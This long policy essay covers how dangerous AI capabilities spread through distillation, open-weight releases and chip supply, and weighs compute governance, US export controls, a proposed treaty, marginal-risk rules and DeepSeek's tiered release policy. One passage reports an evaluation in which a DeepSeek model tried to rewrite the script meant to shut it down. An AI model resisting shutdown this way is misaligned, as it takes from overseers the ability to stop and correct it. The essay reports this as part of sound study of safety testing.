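These are one company's allegations against its competitors. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that the whole industry uses distillation, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fake accounts.

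If the figures are right, they also show why such campaigns are hard to stop. The exchanges alleged in June average about 1,160 per account, probably too few to make any one customer stand out.

It is also unclear how much the campaigns achieved. A White House memorandum in April stated that models built this way don't match the original's full performance and only appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of the earlier GLM-5.1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that distillation can bring China within a few months of the United States, but not level with it.

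Distillation weakens the protection that a hosted model offers. Even if classifiers block every question about a dangerous subject, a follower can still collect millions of harmless answers and use them to train an open-weight model to reason better. That model could then work on the dangerous subject without any classifiers. However, distillation requires access to a model's answers, and outsiders couldn't question the internal models behind the proofs of October and November. Those models' abilities will have to spread more slowly, at least until their developers release something similar.

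### Evidence that the leaders are pulling away

Some evidence suggests that followers are losing ground. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Leading American companies will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and export controls on chips make it harder for Chinese companies to follow. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI describes as Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

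The measured lags give mixed support. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. For cybersecurity, however, AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Mozilla also finds that open-weight models are gaining. The length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months.

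Such extrapolations have a poor record. In June 2026, Dborin extended a trend line on one Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026 (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). Dborin didn't take the forecast entirely seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

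As a rough calculation, suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing budget, and the follower's budget grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of yearly additions to the world's AI computing. If the computing needed for a given ability also falls tenfold a year, the follower has enough after ln(10)/ln(25) years, or about 8.6 months. The lag is about 5.5 months if the requirement falls sixtyfold a year, and almost 14 months if it falls threefold. The measured lags of three to ten months fit the faster rates better, although distillation and training for benchmarks probably explain part of the followers' speed.

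If the leader had a hundred times the follower's budget, the wait at the tenfold rate would double to about 17 months. The leader would be much further ahead at the frontier, but by the spring of 2028 the follower's model could still derive a result that the leader's model could derive today.

### What the publishers could stop

Cheaper chips and better methods let more organizations train a capable model, but someone still has to publish it before others can download it. Pilz and colleagues note that publication removes the cost barrier for everyone else at once. A group that could never afford 10^24 training operations can download the trained model, provided it has the hardware to run it.

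Few companies publish the weights of models near the frontier. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the best-scoring open-weight models came from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Amazon joined them on 1 December with Ergo, which Raschka places 177 days behind the closed frontier. Without the Chinese releases, the lag on Raschka's measure would be about six months instead of three, and it would have been longer before Amazon's release.

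These companies can also change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay in July 2024 arguing that open-source AI was the way forward, but in April 2026 Meta released a leading model, Muse Spark, only as a hosted model. Alibaba did the same that spring with Qwen 3.6 Plus. The Chinese company Baidu moved the other way, giving up its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Z.ai went ahead with releasing GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay, which shows that a publisher can consider danger when deciding whether to release a model.

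If every developer stopped publishing capable models, organizations with 1,000 chips would have to train their own. In the worked example, they could do so two years after the ability first appeared if the requirement fell tenfold a year, or a little over four years after if it fell threefold a year. The slower rate might be more accurate, since followers would have fewer published models to study and build on. Either delay would be a large improvement on a lag of three to ten months. There would also be far fewer holders, because each would need a cluster and people who know how to use it.

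The agreement would have to include every developer near the frontier, since users who want an open-weight model can take the best one available. It would also come too late for models already published. And it would not stop the cost of training from falling, so each year more organizations could build a capable model and decide for themselves whether to restrict it.

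## Computing power as the means of enforcement

Refusals, classifiers and identity checks restrain a model only if its developer chooses to use them. To restrain an unwilling developer, a government must control something the developer needs. Building a leading model takes skilled people, data, algorithms and computing power. People can move abroad, and data and algorithms are easily copied. Computing power comes from physical chips, so most proposals for enforcement start with them.

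Controlling AI through its chips and data centres is called *compute governance*. Girish Sastry and colleagues set out the case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large data centres are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply a customer with chips, and a chip in one building isn't available in another. Inspectors can count chips and work out how much training they could do. Finally, very few companies can make the chips.

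The small number of chip suppliers helps enforcement most. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the supply chain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories can run the process used to make most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. A government with influence over these companies can affect every developer who buys from them. China is building its own supply chain, so this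 influence will probably shrink.

### Training, copying and running

A government could try to stop a capable model from being trained, copied or run at scale. Controlling access to chips helps a great deal in preventing training, because a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks, and a developer who can neither buy nor rent that many can't build one.

Copying a trained model takes hardly any computing power. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters is a file of about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Preventing copies requires good security against theft and some way to stop developers from publishing the weights.

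Running a model also takes chips, and the number depends on the task. A trillion-parameter model needs about 2.8 × 10^19 operations to write 14 million tokens, the number Anthropic's model used on 3-SAT. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, but writing text uses chips inefficiently, so this estimate assumes 10^14. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have just enough memory for the model and would finish in about five hours. The work could take several days if most of the reasoning steps had to be done in sequence.

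Renting is much cheaper than buying. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an hour on a B300, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, cost $7.19 in late November. At that price, renting sixteen chips for five hours cost less than $600. An order this small would not trigger any customer check based on order size, and a buyer with a small private cluster wouldn't face a check at all.

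A search 10,000 times longer would take those sixteen chips more than five years, or 1,000 chips about a month. A cloud company would notice an order of that size. Controlling the computing power used to run models therefore helps against very hard derivations, and against misuse that needs a new run for every victim, as many frauds do. It does little about a result that someone can derive once without much computation and then write down.

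Running a model also gets cheaper quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and by about 40-fold for mid-range tests. At 40-fold, a search that takes 1,000 chips for a month would cost as much in a year's time as using 25 chips for a month costs now.

So controlling chips is most useful for stopping people from training capable models that they won't restrict. Scher and colleagues likewise want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control how people run it.

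### The steps of enforcement

Controls on chips and on the machines that make them come first, because every later step is easier when fewer chips are unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues would allow most chip sales between countries that join their agreement but would require special approval for each sale of chipmaking machines, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory keeps producing new ones. Servicing matters too. China's new immersion lithography tools, which print circuits through a layer of water, aren't yet ready for production. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that American and allied companies are speeding up the tools' progress by continuing to service equipment, and that existing American rules allow the government to respond.

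Governments then need a register of where the chips are. Scher and colleagues think finding a site with 100,000 chips is easy and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sales records can fill some gaps, but only if sellers and buyers tell the truth.

A register shows what developers could train, but to learn what they are actually training, a government can require them to report training runs above a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act does this, as Gomes describes. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, which triggers its strictest duties for such models. In the United States, President Biden ordered officials in 2023 to set up a reporting system. CEPA's *Curbing Code* describes the requirements that the Commerce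 Department later published for leading developers and cloud providers. The requirements never took effect, and President Trump revoked the order.

A licensing requirement is stronger than a reporting requirement because it lets the government refuse permission. The Trump administration has a framework for reviewing advanced models, but officials haven't published it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The US constitution may also limit licensing, because it protects speech and it isn't clear whether model weights count as speech (Vagle 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). A rule against training models above a computing threshold looks safer from this challenge than a rule against publishing their weights, though publication matters most for copying.

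Developers who can't own a cluster can rent one, so cloud companies have to check their customers. A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries offered the kind of chip AI needs. That is a manageable number of countries to regulate. However, a customer can hide behind another company, or divide a large job among several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

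Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. They can measure a data centre's power, heat and network traffic, or ask the operator to declare its jobs and then rerun some of them to see whether the results match. They can also limit what the chips can do. With the methods of 2025, chips exchanged far more data during training than when running a finished model. A data centre with slow connections between its chips could therefore run models for customers but couldn't easily train large ones.

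In future, the chips themselves might help with enforcement. With *attestation*, a chip produces a signed record that lets outsiders check what it has run. Gomes prefers this to restricting models, because developers could still publish weights while the hardware limited what people did with them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a skilled state that feared getting caught. Existing chips would need new parts or replacement, and until then anyone could avoid the checks by using an old one.

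All of these methods are better at distinguishing training a model from running it than at distinguishing a harmless run from a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues say this about their own proposal. A model searching for a way to break a cipher uses power and memory much as it would on any other mathematics problem.

Lastly, someone has to punish violations. A government can fine or imprison people in its own territory, and can sanction companies abroad or refuse them chips. These penalties work better against training than against a derivation. Inspectors may have time to stop a large training run, which lasts for weeks, but a derivation may take only an afternoon.

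### What American chip controls have done

The United States has tried the first of these steps on a large scale. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, mainly to limit the AI models Chinese companies can train. These controls are the best available evidence of how well governments can keep computing power from developers who want it, although containing dangerous results was never their main purpose.

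Export controls have had some effect. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, but adds that DeepSeek built highly competitive open-weight models anyway.

Some chips are smuggled past export controls. Gomes reports that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers. At roughly $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Together in one cluster, they could complete 10^26 operations in less than eight months. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes allegations that Moonshot also used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop Kimi K3, an earlier version of its leading open-weight model.

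Chinese companies could also use the chips legally by renting them in other countries. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Nobody had to ship the chips to China, so the controls on shipments didn't apply.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule brings remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing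 to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but exempts many American-owned projects.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 has 15,824 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, counted across all data centres that work together as one. In low-precision arithmetic, that many chips would need about four years for a training run of 10^26 operations, but only about 15 days for one of 10^24. The limit therefore seriously hinders training a frontier model but does little to prevent training one that would have been at the frontier a few years ago. A company that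 could use several data centres without linking them might get further, if its training method worked across unlinked sites.

The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These sources might have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. The newspaper also reports that Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. One source blamed the delay so far partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, so chips are only part of the explanation.

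If Moonshot's estimate is right, the rule would cause a modest delay. With a release every year instead of every six months, an ability that just missed one Moonshot model would appear in the next after twelve months instead of six. The open-weight lag also depends on whichever company publishes first, so Moonshot's delay would matter less if a rival with enough chips kept to its schedule. It is too early to measure any of this. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

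The rule does not affect people elsewhere who have already downloaded Moonshot's weights. A user in London or São Paulo can still run them on rented chips.

### Why published weights fall outside export controls

American export law generally doesn't cover technology and software that anyone can obtain freely. Officials license exports to particular buyers or countries, and a file available to everyone has no particular buyer.

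The Biden administration kept this principle when it extended export controls to models in January 2025. Its rule created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, points out that the rule excluded models with published weights. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign data centre, but not to publish them. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and the regulation of 19 November removed the category.

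Removing the exemption wouldn't achieve much for models that are already public. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that export controls on open models would probably be porous and ineffective. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

One such point is the period before release. In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model instead of the chips that train it. Khawam explains that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order worked quickly, if clumsily, because Anthropic still had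 the only copies.

A government could review open-weight models at the same point. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on such models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. This requirement would cover American companies that publish weights, such as Amazon.

The United States can influence a Chinese publisher only indirectly. It can withhold chips, cloud computing and access to the hosted models that the publisher might learn from. It can also add the company to the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said in July that Washington seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies, and reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese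 AI, including open-weight models. A Chinese restriction would probably do more for containment than an American listing, because it could stop a release directly.

### Thresholds and inspections in a proposed treaty

American rules don't cover chips made in China or models trained at home by countries that disagree with Washington. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cover nearly everyone. They chose its limits to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, rather than to contain dangerous knowledge. The draft is still useful because it gives numbers for every step of enforcement.

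The main limits concern training. They are listed below with the time it would take to reach each one on a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the treaty would leave unmonitored, and on a cluster of 760, roughly the limit in the American remote-access rule.

| Training run | Treatment under the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | up to a week | up to 4 hours |
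| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | a week to 2 years | 4 hours to 15 days |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | more than 2 years | more than 15 days |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 | Prohibited | more than 10 weeks | more than 36 hours |

The draft's limit of sixteen chips is low, but a low limit is necessary because anyone who could keep 760 chips without supervision could break the main prohibition in about two weeks.

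Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every larger cluster into a declared facility and hand over a register of its chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could watch the facilities continuously, and if they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Before starting a training run that needs approval, the developer would have to submit all its code and data and get written agreement from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that few governments would accept this today.

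Keeping the chips at known sites makes cheating easier to detect, but a country that seized a site could advance very quickly. A government that expelled the inspectors and took over a site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 operations in less than three hours, and 10^26 in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues recognize this danger, and the draft allows for devices that could disable chips remotely. They also considered destroying the chips, which would force a cheating country to spend years building new ones, but judged that this wasn't clearly worth losing useful AI services.

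A larger gap in containment is that the treaty would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and they concede that governments can't feasibly stop people from using the many whose weights are published. The treaty would restrict only large amounts of further training. Training a trillion-parameter model on another ten billion tokens about one subject takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, which would need approval but wouldn't be prohibited. If today's open-weight models can already derive a dangerous result, limiting training next year can't contain it.

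### Why the treaty also limits research

A limit on operations works only as long as dangerous models need more operations than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold every year, a rate at the slow end of recent estimates. They worry even more about sudden jumps. The invention of the Transformer alone reduced the computing required about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Inspectors might have no warning of the next jump. Someone could also find an approach to AI that hardly needs special chips, which would leave the treaty's inspectors with very little to inspect.

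The draft therefore limits research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, spread it over unmonitored sites or produce better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Larger permitted training runs could use only methods from an approved list, and an unfamiliar method would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think the limits can be policed because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. They also think AI systems may start doing it themselves, which would make the number of skilled people a less useful guide to whether policing is feasible.

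They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend them only as necessary. The restrictions also face the weakest-link problem themselves. A more efficient training method is knowledge that other people can work out, so governments would have to contain it in the same way as the dangerous results that the treaty helps to contain, with every capable researcher and model as a possible leak. The method may even be harder to contain, because it is worth a lot of money to people who don't want to harm anyone.

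### When less computing is enough

Chatham House's general objection to compute controls is that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and designs, and that laboratories with fewer chips adapt to the shortage. A possible example is GLM-5.4, which The Business Times reports Z.ai released on 23 November, while its larger model was late. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If Z.ai is right, better design made up for a good deal of missing hardware.

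The objection implies that a treaty's fixed threshold will gradually stop covering the abilities it was written for. Suppose an ability needs 10^26 training operations today. Sixteen unmonitored H100s can complete 5 × 10^23 in a year, or 1/200 of that. A private owner could start training a model with that ability in just under five years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or in 2.3 years if it falls tenfold.

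Governments could lower the threshold to keep pace. At a threefold yearly fall, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. At a tenfold fall, it would be below two after the first year. Governments would then have to register computers in homes and small offices, which would be expensive and seriously intrude on private life. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible, and are certain that it isn't morally desirable. Inspectors may already struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips, and the search would get harder each year.

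Controlling research addresses the cause of the problem. If it slowed the yearly fall from threefold to 1.3-fold, the wait in the same example would rise from almost five years to about twenty. In theory this is the most effective reply, but it would block useful science along with the dangerous kind, and it would require permanent monitoring of researchers and nearly universal cooperation.

Governments could instead accept that chip controls only delay the spread of an ability. A second article on Just Security takes roughly this view of export controls, which it says "may buy time" but can no longer determine who leads in AI. This is the least demanding response, since governments could keep their limits at large clusters, which are fairly easy to find. But companies still lose sales, harmless projects still go without chips, and people outside any restriction can eventually derive the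 dangerous result. The delay is most useful when people can use it to build a defence, such as a replacement for a broken cipher. If nobody knows how to defend against a weapon, delaying it by a few years still has value, but the danger afterwards is the same.

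## Foreign developers and the pull towards the least restricted

Chip controls can slow a foreign developer, but they can't make it restrict the models it does build. The developer and its government decide that, and both can see what their competitors allow. A company that expects restrictions to drive its customers to competitors has a reason to keep those restrictions light, and a government may reason the same way about its whole industry.

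### The day after the directive

A US directive of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. On 13 June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July.

For those 19 days, a programmer in Berlin or Seoul couldn't use Anthropic's best models at all, but could download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and run it on rented chips. The directive applied to two models from one American company and had no effect on Z.ai. Economists call it *substitution* when a product becomes harder to get and people turn to the nearest alternative. Here the alternative had fewer restrictions than the product it replaced.

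Z.ai had almost certainly planned the release before the directive, since nobody trains and tests a large model in a day. The timing therefore doesn't show that the directive caused the release. It also doesn't show how many of Anthropic's users switched.

GLM-5.2 was also a much weaker model, four to seven months behind closed models in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. It could probably replace Fable 5 for much everyday programming, and it could derive roughly what closed models could the winter before. But it couldn't produce a dangerous result that required Fable 5's abilities, and the directive did briefly keep foreign users from using Fable 5 to get one. The first open-weight model with hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's restricted models was GLM-5.3, which came later in the summer.

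A developer that restricts a leading model starts losing customers long before the restriction stops containing anything. Most customers don't need the strongest model and can leave as soon as a decent alternative exists, but someone who wants a particular dangerous result has to wait until an unrestricted model can derive it. The developer therefore loses business at once, while the benefit of its caution goes mostly to other people and lasts only until open-weight models catch up.

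### Why Chinese companies publish their best models

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives several reasons why Chinese companies publish their models despite the expense of training them. Attention helps start-ups find investors and staff, as DeepSeek's success showed. Alibaba may win cloud customers among people who already use its Qwen models. Chinese companies are also short of chips, which makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model, and people who download the weights run the model on their own hardware. Cheap open-weight models undercut the expensive services of American companies, which may please the Chinese government, since it resents American chip controls.

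American export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train a strong model, but if Webster is right about the chips, the controls also give those developers a reason to publish the model instead of hosting it. A slightly later model that everyone can download may be worse for containment than an earlier one that stays on the developer's computers.

These reasons could weaken. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe the companies' commercial strategies as diverse and their long-term prospects as uncertain, and find that Chinese government support has played a substantial part and may not continue. A company that publishes its models to become known may stop once it is known and has enough chips to sell access to them.

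### Rules that judge a model by what it adds

Some developers have safety rules that depend on what their competitors do. Under a *marginal-risk rule*, a developer judges a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available, so it may release a model that can help with an attack if people can already get equally good help elsewhere.

The rule takes different forms. Under Meta's safety framework of February 2025, a model met the definition of danger only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a new model wouldn't meet it if another could do the same. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk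 of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can follow to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, contains a similar exemption for security. Developers of the riskiest models commit to protecting them against theft and unauthorized access, but the commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. This holds if the two models differ only in overall quality, but a model that is worse on average can still be better at one dangerous task.

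The best defence of these rules is that withholding what is already available protects nobody. Once one holder is certain to leak the knowledge, the others cannot contain it by being careful. If an open-weight model can already derive a result that fits on one page, a second developer that withholds its own model gives up sales and useful research without containing the result. Withholding the model may even do harm, because defenders lose a tool that attackers can get elsewhere.

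This defence depends on the two models being equivalent. The new one may run on a tenth of the hardware, or solve in one attempt a problem that takes the old one fifty. Harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud, can increase even if the new model is no more capable. Competitors can also learn from it and publish something stronger sooner. And a company can't know that the dangerous ability is already available unless somebody has tested the old model properly, and such tests are difficult.

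A closed model hosted with classifiers and identity checks may be able to derive a result without making it available to the public. A developer that treats that model's abilities as already available, and so publishes the weights of an equally capable model, adds a great deal of danger while appearing to add none. OpenAI's clause avoids this mistake because it applies only if the other system lacks comparable safeguards.

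### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether to release a model. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that people have described it as China's first policy on frontier risks written specifically for open-weight releases. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day. The article relies on copies that other people had saved. It isn't clear why DeepSeek removed the document or whether it still means to follow the policy.

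The policy reaffirms DeepSeek's commitment to open weights, then requires tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, explains that the model gets a separate tier in each area and that its overall ranking doesn't count. This closes the gap in the European exemption, because a model that is exceptionally good at hacking is rated on that ability even if its average is mediocre.

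| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without outside filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin |

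程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that for L2 models, DeepSeek will prioritize safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the models in stages. Approval to offer a model as a hosted service doesn't include approval to publish its weights. If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't go ahead with the release.

A *red line* marks a level of danger that a developer shouldn't reach. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 describes five kinds of red line across the four areas. Each one specifies the setting a model operates in, the source of the threat and what the model makes possible. The tiers depend on how good other companies' models are, but a red line defined this way stays the same when a competitor releases a stronger model.

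Testing a model without its filters can change the result a great deal. In an evaluation Concordia AI published in November, about a week before the policy, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of cases without DeepSeek's filters and in 12% with them. Someone who tested only the hosted service, with its filters, would have underestimated the unfiltered rate by a factor of more than three.

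DeepSeek leaves itself a lot of discretion. It relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and it hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margins. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The policy does separate the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, which should make it harder to bias the results. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

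### How the reference points climb

Two of the policy's three boundaries are set by other developers' models, so the same ability can pass through all three tiers without becoming more or less dangerous. The invented scores below illustrate this for one risk area. The red line is at 130. At the start, the strongest open-weight model scores 100 and the best closed model scores 120.

| Release | Score | Best open-weight model before | Best closed model | Tier | Best open-weight model after |
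|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first model | 98 | 100 | 120 | L1 | 100 |
| DeepSeek's second | 108 | 100 | 120 | L2 | 108 |
| DeepSeek's third | 118 | 108 | 120 | L2 | 118 |
| DeepSeek's fourth | 124 | 118 | 135 | L2 | 124 |
| A model from a company with no red lines | 134 | 124 | 135 | none | 134 |
| DeepSeek's fifth | 132 | 134 | 135 | L1 | 134 |

The first release changes nothing, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than something people already have. The second and third each raise the open-weight reference point. After the second, any developer using the same rule would need only a routine evaluation to publish a model that scores 106, instead of the red-line analysis required before.

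By the fourth release, closed models have improved to 135, so a score of 124, which would have been in the top tier at the start, is now in the middle tier. DeepSeek no longer has to show the safety margin that the top tier requires, even though the closed models may be well guarded and nobody can download them. The committee could still insist on a margin and would have good reason to.

The red line works up to this point. DeepSeek has to analyse every L2 and L3 model against a line that stays at 130 however much the reference points rise, so if it applies the analysis honestly, its own releases can't push those points past 130. This is an advantage over a purely comparative rule, under which each release could justify the next indefinitely.

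Then a company with no red lines publishes a model that scores above 130. DeepSeek's next model scores 132, but it now counts as L1 because a stronger model is available, so it needs only a routine evaluation. DeepSeek might still refuse to release it, since the policy forbids releases with unacceptable risk, but the tier no longer requires the analysis that would reveal the risk.

DeepSeek could fix this by applying the red-line analysis in every tier. Holding back the model that scores 132 would do little for containment, because the one that scores 134 is already out. But it would prevent a mistake if the other model's score were overstated, and it would avoid adding a cheaper or more convenient source. It would also keep the rule clear for other publishers. If each publisher waives its red line once another crosses it, the least careful one sets the limit for all of them.

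Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one that is easy to miss. Suppose each release adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack. A committee might reasonably accept each increase, but after ten releases the chance would have risen by ten points. 程 reports that DeepSeek records both the marginal contribution of a release and the cumulative one, so the committee could at least see the total. Only a limit on the total would stop it from growing.

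### What Beijing wants

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks the many people who took this as a promise that China would go on publishing its models misread it. In the same speech Xi called for stronger awareness of risk and for "security and controllability", and he ended by urging better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan, before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

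Webster is sure that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts the common suggestion that the government will change its mind once models help dissidents, because officials already control the domestic internet closely and the most capable models need expensive hardware. A threat to Chinese computer systems seems more likely to change officials' minds. An American and British assessment had rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind in hacking ability, so that threat may not have looked urgent in the summer.

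GLM-5.3 made the problem more urgent. Z.ai released the model's weights after a two-week delay, and Beijing evidently allowed it. Yet Chinese officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a July Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export controls. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that the draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. The commerce ministry gave misuse as one of its reasons,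 and mentioned AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself.

The draft treats hosted and published models differently. Foreigners could still use a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Exports of open-source technology would need a simplified licence, and anything already public would be exempt. Very little would change if officials approved every application, but if they refused licences for the most dangerous releases, some future open-weight models would become hosted ones, as containment requires.

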